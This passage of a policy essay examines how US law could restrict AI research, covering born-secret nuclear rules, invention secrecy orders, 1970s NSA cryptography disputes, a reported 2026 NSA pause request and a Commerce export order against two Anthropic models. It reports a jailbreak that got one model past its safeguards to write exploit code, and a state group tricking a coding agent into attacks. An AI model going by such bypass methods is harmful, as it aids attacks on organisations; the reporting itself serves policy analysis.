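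To check whether a model's answers contain secrets, someone has to compare them with the secrets, which a developer's ordinary testers aren't cleared to see. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear way to request an evaluation, because informal conversations with officials may serve a few big companies but not the smaller ones. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. If a capable model can do the same for anyone who asks, restricting access to plutonium may make more sense than restricting information.

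An official could not use the Act to classify information about hacking, biology or the methods used to train a model, because none of it is nuclear data. But a new way to enrich uranium counts as Restricted Data, so a company could produce Restricted Data unintentionally if its AI system invented a successor to SILEX while doing ordinary chemistry research.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventions in any field, but only after someone has filed a patent application. It is now part of the patent law in the U.S. Code, as the chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must issue a secrecy order. The office then withholds the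 patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention.

An order lasts for up to a year, and the office can renew it every year while the agency says the national interest requires it. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 35, §181*, an order in force during a war continues until a year after the war ends, and one in force during a declared national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. An inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knows of an order and deliberately reveals the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison or both, according to PolicyRisk's *§186 Penalty*.

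Inventors can claim compensation for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. They apply first to the agency that asked for the order. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The inventor has to prove the value of a product that the law has kept off the market.

At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. The office issued 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and cancelled 40. *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of patent law, gives a later but less certain count of 6,543.

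Most of these orders cover inventions made with government support, the Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted. Officials call an order on a private inventor with no connection to the government a "John Doe" order. There were 25 in 2023 and none in 2024, so private inventors account for none of that year's sharp rise in new orders. The NSA sponsored only two of the 356 orders. It had used such orders against academic cryptographers in the 1970s, with poor results.

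The Act gives officials power over a company only if it shows them its invention, so a frontier AI company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Its valuable methods are mostly trade secrets, which nobody has to register and which the law protects only while the owner keeps them confidential. The company also has little reason to want a patent, since a training method may be out of date before an examiner reads the application. To get about twenty years of exclusive rights, it would have to explain the invention, eventually to the public, and no company would want to publish its weights that way.

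### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

Even where a statute makes information secret, the government may need a court to stop someone from publishing it. A ban imposed in advance of publication is a prior restraint, and American judges have presumed since *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931 that such bans violate the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. Merely citing national security does not overcome this presumption. The most quoted version of the test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which the government lost. It allows a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

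The government did persuade a judge eight years later. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and worked out from public material how a hydrogen bomb functions. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the result as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland wanted to show that nuclear secrecy kept citizens out of a debate without protecting the knowledge.

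The government sued in March 1979. It accepted that many of the facts were public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed "in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren was uneasy about suppressing an article, but he granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban until a full trial. He reasoned that the right to speak is worth little to people killed in a nuclear war, and that a mistake in the magazine's favour could never be corrected. Zhang and Henderson point out that he spent little time on the magazine's intentions. Once he decided that the article could do harm, he largely assumed that its publishers had reason to believe it could.

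The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in the same state, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that contained essentially the same information. The government could no longer keep the information secret, so it dropped the case. The injunction lapsed, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. According to Quist, this is the only time the government has gone to court to enforce its control of Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply.

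The case ended before any higher court ruled, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when the government applies it to a private citizen. Judge Warren's decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned Morland's reconstruction of knowledge that government scientists had produced and classified years earlier. A court would have even less precedent to rely on if an AI company had made a discovery that the government didn't already know about.

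### Could Congress make AI research born secret?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply this law to AI. Mark and Scher both work at organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and think governments should restrict it, so the obstacles they admit deserve some weight. They find that different parts of a company's work have different levels of protection, depending largely on whether people or machines read them.

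Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write these in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They cite *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which an academic won the right to publish encryption code, and *Junger v. Daley*, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code. Protection might be weaker for a company's code, since part of the concern in *Bernstein* was academic freedom.

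Research papers are the clearest case because they exist to communicate. An order against publishing one would be an ordinary prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the demanding test from the Pentagon Papers case. Marking a paper "secret" doesn't avoid this test, because the government would still have to ask a judge to stop the author from publishing.

Mark and Scher argue that model weights probably have no First Amendment protection, because people don't read the trillion numbers for ideas and a computer uses them as instructions. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only a computer can follow, and read *Bernstein* as refusing protection to object code. This is the weakest legal step in their argument. *Bernstein* was about source code, so the court did not need to decide whether object code is protected, and the government stopped contesting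 the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

Mark and Scher also discuss a reasonable objection, that a language model is unlike other machinery because its function is to produce language. They expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, and a judge who agreed might hesitate to treat the model's weights like the plans for other machinery. I still expect the government to have an easier time restricting weights than papers, but it would be unwise to count on an easy win.

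The leading AI companies would rarely make these free speech arguments in court, at least about their methods and weights, because they don't want to publish those either. They would object to classification because it would let the government decide which of their employees could work on the model. Free speech cases would more likely come from university researchers, developers of open models, and engineers who leave a company and want to talk about their work.

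If a government did have to justify a ban, it would have better evidence than in September 2025, when Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. Its lawyers could now show a judge the software flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview. Those flaws would best support a narrow request, such as a ban on publishing working code that breaks into unpatched hospital systems. Such code threatens immediate harm, and a court might well forbid publication until the hospitals had installed a repair. A paper describing a better way to train models would cause harm only if someone read it, found the chips and the engineers, trained a system and then misused it. The Pentagon Papers test would therefore be hardest to meet for training methods, which are what a government in a technological race would most want to keep from its rivals.

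Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has authority to classify private AI research and that Congress would have to grant it. They offer the Atomic Energy Act as a model. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. A statute could grant that authority, but it could not override the First Amendment, and the only precedent for enforcing a born-secret rule against a publisher is the case the government dropped in 1979.

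Congress would also have trouble writing the definition. The first draft of the 1946 Act tried to leave basic nuclear science unrestricted and control only the related technical information. Quist records that legislators found the two too hard to separate, so the final version controlled nearly everything. They could do this because a wartime government project had produced most of the recent knowledge and employed the people who had it. AI research is spread across companies, universities and foreign countries, and much of it is published. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI development has lower physical barriers than bomb-making, and that the internet has made research secrecy harder to enforce.

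Keeping a single result secret can still make a large difference. In 1940 American physicists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured the same property incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But the Americans were lucky that the Germans made this mistake. Brueckner and the Livermore laboratory both came up with laser fusion within a decade, and AI has far more people and money, so others may soon discover a withheld method.

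Speed would also be a problem. Mark and Scher calculate that the routine approval an agency needs to collect information from companies can take 208 days, though the stages they list add up to more than that. Ordinary rulemaking adds months of review and public comment. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process. Otherwise, the agency might still be defining a sensitive method when companies had already moved on to another.

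Congress had to change the nuclear law once private industry needed the knowledge. The 1954 Act relaxed the standard for declassification, and from 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission gave companies permits to use Restricted Data in civilian work. People who needed only the less sensitive data could get a lower grade of clearance. The nuclear power industry barely existed then, so it could hire and grow within those rules. An equivalent law for AI would need permits and clearances ready from the first day, because AI companies already employ thousands of people, many of them foreign nationals, and have customers waiting for the next model.

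## Asking researchers to stop: the case of cryptography

In the autumn of 2026, according to several news reports, the NSA asked America's leading AI companies to stop looking for new ways to break encryption. No statute clearly allowed it to order them to stop. The agency had been in a similar legal position in the late 1970s, when it tried to restrain university researchers and had more success with requests than with threats.

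### What cryptography protects

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, says it is behind the padlock in a web browser, which protects shopping and banking. Most secure connections start with public-key cryptography. A person publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret the matching key that unscrambles it. An eavesdropper could in principle calculate the secret key from the public one, but this would require solving a mathematical problem that seems to take far too long, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, explains that this security rests on unproven assumptions, so a new method could make such a problem much easier.

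A code-breaking agency that finds a way to break a cipher would want to keep it secret so that it can read the messages of people who still trust the cipher. A defender may also want to keep it secret, at least for a while, because replacing a cipher that millions of devices use takes years. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history written for the National Academies, mentions that the NSA was then working on codes and equipment meant to last until 2030, while some machines still in service dated from soon after the Second World War.

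### The letter and the secrecy orders

For decades the NSA had almost no domestic competition in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. The NSA acknowledged that they had used no secret material, but it regarded the technique as classified anyway, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

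In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and would soon hold a conference where Hellman would present more. Meyer warned that articles on encryption fell under the export rules for weapons and that their authors might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director later denied that it had tried to suppress the work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

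Hellman had already asked the agency's staff which subjects he should avoid, and they would not tell him, presumably because the answer would have shown what the agency cared about. This is a basic difficulty with asking researchers to keep secrets, since they can't cooperate fully without knowing what to protect.

Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that Hellman could legally publish. Neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prevent it, and a prosecution under the arms export law might have failed on First Amendment grounds. Schwartz added that the university would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him. At the conference in October, Hellman presented his two students' papers while they stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action. He presented the papers himself because a long court case would have been harder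 on the students than on a professor with tenure.

The Invention Secrecy Act gave the NSA a firmer legal basis. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later he received a secrecy order with no justification, end date or information on how to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners received one for the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Time magazine reported that the device cost about $100, and that before the order the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, both of which they had refused.

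Nicolai's device divided the NSA. A reader's comment beneath Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes the agency's history of the dispute. The research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting American communications opposed an order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that the scrambler used well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate wanted the order, and the new director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security".

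The inventors protested, and newspapers covered both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, about two months after he received it, and Nicolai's in October. It had statutory authority for both orders, so a lack of legal power was only part of the NSA's trouble in those years.

### Voluntary review

Inman went to California to ask the researchers why they cared about cryptography, and learned that businesses would soon need it for their computers. The NSA had not noticed this. He still worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the agency couldn't read, so he sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act. Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less Pentagon control over commerce and research, and the bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history.

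That left persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education created a nine-member study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of every cryptography paper but rejected it, partly because its members, none of whom had sought a clearance, could not assess how much secrecy the agency needed. They proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author would be free to ignore the committee's advice.

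Davida, one of the nine, dissented. He argued that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge with a direct use in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, in a field that published fewer than a hundred a year. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein attributed this to unusual conditions, since the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. But the agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through as more people joined the field. The review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a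 law review note that argued for legislation, had already declared the scheme a failure.

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. It reviewed proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, but missed the one that helped pay for RSA, the best-known public-key system, because Ronald Rivest had described his plans too generally for the agency to spot the threat. When Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, applied for a grant, the NSA offered to fund him itself. He protested, fearing his work would be classified. The Foundation funded him instead, on condition that he let it review potentially sensitive results for up to sixty days before publication.

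Decades later Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments had taken up the new ciphers more slowly than he had expected, so the harm to intelligence was smaller too. If he had to decide again, he would want to know how quickly good encryption could reach American companies. Hellman believed he had been mostly right to publish, but admitted that in the heat of the argument he had followed his ego.

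### Discoveries made twice

British intelligence had discovered public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman, and kept it secret. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, showed in 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. Diffie and Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976 without knowing of this work. Rivest, Adi Shamir and Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, which is essentially what Cocks had found. GCHQ did not publicly acknowledge its work until December 1997.

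GCHQ was well placed to keep its work secret, because its mathematicians were state employees bound by law to keep quiet, and they did. Even so, secrecy gave Britain a lead of only about six years on the idea and four on Cocks's method. Outsiders caught up without any leak, because computers were spreading and people outside GCHQ had begun to work on the same problem.

One method of attacking ciphers stayed secret for about 16 years. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used for decades. Its researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker learns about the key by encrypting pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them and studying how that difference changes. They strengthened the cipher against this attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published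 it in 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that his team had known about it since 1974.

IBM kept an attack secret for about sixteen years without a court order, which is the most encouraging precedent for the NSA's requests of 2026. But no other company was involved, and for much of that time very few people outside government were studying how to break ciphers.

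### Export limits and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s, American law treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Officials generally let companies sell mass-market products abroad only with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about a trillion. In 1995 a researcher in France tried them until he found the right one, which took about eight days on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so nobody could come close to finding a 128-bit key this way.

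The export limits slowed the spread of strong encryption, even inside the United States, because many companies preferred not to build a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. But foreign companies could still sell the products that American companies were barred from exporting. The rules also did not cover printed books, so volunteers in Europe obtained the encryption program PGP by scanning its published source code page by page.

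Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper that explained it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 to challenge the rules, and the next year a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials could refuse permission without clear standards, firm deadlines or proper review by a court.

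The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which meant the panel's opinion no longer counted as precedent. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case later ended without a ruling from a higher court. Bernstein got to publish, but the constitutional question was less settled than accounts of his victory usually suggest. Commercial pressure influenced the government's decision at least as much as the lawsuit, because online commerce needed strong encryption and American companies were losing sales.

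### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

In July 2026 Anthropic still published the attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. A commentator quoted by Willison (2026) thought the timing was about as good as it could be, because the internet was already moving from its old public-key ciphers to "post-quantum" ones, which should withstand quantum computers, and people could find flaws in the candidates before depending on them. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine, all at once, the hard mathematical problems that ciphers rely on.

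In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics but do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

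The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. Outsiders therefore had little to check, but the NSA had briefed the British government. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

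Discussing the rumours of late November, Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a cipher with a mathematical weakness may still take too much computing power to break. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. That would explain why officials could be alarmed about the research without being worried about the present danger.

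### The request to pause

The fullest account of the pauses is a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google almost completely stopped its work in November. Neither source said when OpenAI's pause began.

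The pause may not have been total. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency wanted any further work to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. He said one reason for the request was that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research and use it to break encryption. On that reasoning, a company creates a risk by making the discovery, even if it intends to publish nothing.

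All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the NSA disputes at least part of it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was pushing back against reports that it had asked for pauses. The companies' statement mentions consultation with the government but no pause.

Some cryptographic work continued to reach the public. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on certain lattice problems, a family of mathematical problems on which leading post-quantum ciphers depend. The attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use. The companies say that these papers are unrelated to the withheld weaknesses, so the government seems either to have distinguished between findings or to have let Anthropic decide whether to publish the lattice papers.

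### The proposed rules

Reuters' sources said the NSA had shown the companies proposals that went well beyond a pause. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA was also considering requiring that it see any significant findings first.

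Reuters could not determine whether the government intended these as formal requirements or, if so, how it would impose them, which agency would police them or how widely they would apply. It also could not establish how the NSA would enforce the clearance rule. Governments often require clearances from private employees who do sensitive government work, but have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

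The proposals would be easy to carry out by agreement but much harder to impose. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also reported their findings to the government, though no known law required them to. The ownership condition in the classification order would be an obstacle to a compulsory version. If the first look gave the NSA power to delay publication, a court might also find that it had the same faults the appeals panel identified in Bernstein's case. The government could instead write the conditions into contracts or try export law, which the Commerce Department administers.

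Clearances would have the largest effect on staff. American AI companies employ foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict key research to Americans. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

### Who should decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with the government. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption a special case, because the state has such a strong interest in it. He said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. A good argument for this view is that a company can't know which foreign systems the NSA is reading or which American ones would take longest to repair, and its commercial interest in announcing a breakthrough may conflict with the public's interest in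 a delay.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser was more moderate. She accepts that researchers should delay disclosing a flaw in a working system until others have had time to respond, but she objects to slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction is sound. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were apparently cooperating with a policy they had doubts about, cited her argument in their own statement.

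Her distinction matters more now than it did in the 1970s. The NSA then mostly wanted to keep good ciphers out of foreign hands, and publication helped anyone who needed protection. In 2026 it wanted to contain new attacks, which help attackers until people replace the cipher, so there is a better case for temporary silence. A halt to research is harder to defend, because governments and companies are rushing to adopt post-quantum ciphers and need researchers to check those for flaws too.

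Giving the NSA a first look also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It could keep a weakness secret for its own use while American companies remained exposed. In December it did the opposite and urged a faster change of ciphers, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did so every time.

### A few companies and the same mathematics

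The NSA had fewer people to persuade in 2026 than if thousands of academics could have done the same work. Three companies could stop much of the most advanced American research, because their managers could tell employees to work on something else. After the June export order against Anthropic and the delay to GPT-5.6, the companies also had more reason to agree than a tenured professor would. The voluntary review of the 1980s also worked best while the field was small.

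But Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, apparently within a few months of each other. Their statement doesn't specify whether they found the same one. If they did, the second company rediscovered it much faster than others rediscovered public-key cryptography or IBM's attack. If they found different ones, there may be more to find. Either way, a third company with a comparable model and enough computing power would have a fair chance of finding a weakness. However, the two companies use similar methods, share a scientific literature and have staff who move between them, so their results are weaker evidence of what a laboratory in China could find than of what another in California could.

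A pause could still be useful if it delays rivals until people have replaced the weak ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and complained that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. Nobody can predict from a general lead of 90 days when a Chinese laboratory will find a particular flaw. But if the estimates are roughly right, by early March 2027 a Chinese model could match the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing, and both companies may still be replacing their own ciphers then.

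## Export licence orders against a released model

The pauses in cryptography research depended on the companies' agreement, but earlier that year the Commerce Department had not waited for agreement before restricting two of Anthropic's models. On 12 June 2026 it told the company to get an export licence before giving any foreigner access to them, and within hours nobody anywhere could use either model. The government can issue such an order under export law without classifying any information. The company keeps its model, and its American staff and customers need no clearance, but it needs officials' permission to supply foreigners. If officials refuse, or take months to answer, the company loses its foreign market.

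### How an export order works

American companies that send goods, software or technical information abroad must follow the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually sorts controlled items into categories on a public list, which exporters can use to check whether they need a licence.

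The bureau can act faster and in private by sending an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement can apply as soon as the letter arrives, and the bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters dealt with particular buyers, and a public rule often followed.

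An export also does not have to cross a border. If a company in Texas explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, section 734.13(b) of the regulations. Under this rule, any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Foreign persons include students and engineers on temporary visas, but not American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

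### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the best hacking model in existence, and the safeguards were most of the difference between it and Fable 5.

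Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it.

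The two sides disagree about what happened after the report reached the government. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein also gives Anthropic's account, which is that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that were already known. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. The claims of a refusal and an approval each come from only one side.

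Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence, until further notice, to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including deemed exports. Reuters, which also obtained the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. It apparently gave no evidence for this, and Anthropic had to guess that the jailbreak had prompted the letter.

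The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. They lost access anyway, for practical reasons that follow from one another:

1. The ban followed nationality and not location, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking connections from abroad. A French student in Ohio was off limits, while an American in Paris was not.
2. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't show citizenship.
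3. Many people reached the models through somebody else's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists internal company tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes requests to a model automatically. Even if Anthropic had known that a customer was American, it would not have known who worked there.
4. There was no time to build a check. Anthropic understood the order to apply immediately. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, puts the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes.
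5. One mistake could have exposed the company to prosecution, so it switched off both models for everybody.

Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that these might include the researchers best able to fix the weakness.

### Restoration

Anthropic's technical staff then talked to officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 when the recipients were organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). More than 100 American companies and agencies could have the model again. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and cited officials' evaluation of "diversion risks"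 as part of the reasoning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the less guarded version, became available again first. This sequence makes sense if officials cared mostly about who the users were, since they could read a list of a hundred organisations but not a list of Fable's customers. Concern about users may also explain why the June order covered Mythos 5, even though the Amazon report was about safeguards that Mythos 5 largely lacked. Semafor had reported American concern that some Mythos partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, were too closely linked to China.

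Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Spencer Fane both report that Lutnick's letter cites three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and to report malicious activity.

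Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised designated officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and help from its engineers in testing them. It would tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share threat reports with it before publishing them. It would also provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research, and set up teams to work on shared priorities. Finally, it would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

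Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government, and the company may well have been willing to offer the rest. But in the letter, Commerce reserved the right to consider "reimposing a license requirement" if Anthropic broke the commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for this and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

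### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions that the June letter relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user, or serve a military intelligence purpose, in certain countries.

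**Emerging technology.** An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The main objection is that Commerce seems to have skipped the Act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which includes consultation between agencies and public notice. In July the head of the bureau, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed to a House committee that there had been no interagency review. He said none was necessary because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

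That may describe "is informed" letters fairly, but it doesn't address section 4817, whose process comes earlier, when officials decide that something is an emerging technology. The government's better argument rests on the word "interim". A temporary control would be of little use if it had to wait for public comment, so Congress presumably meant officials to act first in some cases. This argument would have weakened with every month the order stayed in force.

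Critics of the order tend to understate the factual case on military intelligence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. An official who feared that Chinese intelligence would exploit a more capable model could therefore cite a recent example involving the same company.

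The difficulty is the order's breadth. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls this use of it unprecedented. The government could reply that spies use front companies and borrowed accounts, so a user who seems to be Norwegian may not be. But spies can also borrow American accounts, which the order did not cover. When the bureau wrote a public rule on the diversion of advanced chips in November, it extended the licence requirement to only five countries where it saw a higher risk, such as Malaysia and Brazil.

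The military intelligence rule lets Commerce act quickly by letter, but it covers only certain countries. The emerging technology power is not limited to a list of countries but requires a slower process. No court has decided whether Commerce may combine the quick procedure of the first with the wider reach of the second.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Both provisions apply only if something has been exported, and the government's position is weakest on that point. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the order might control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

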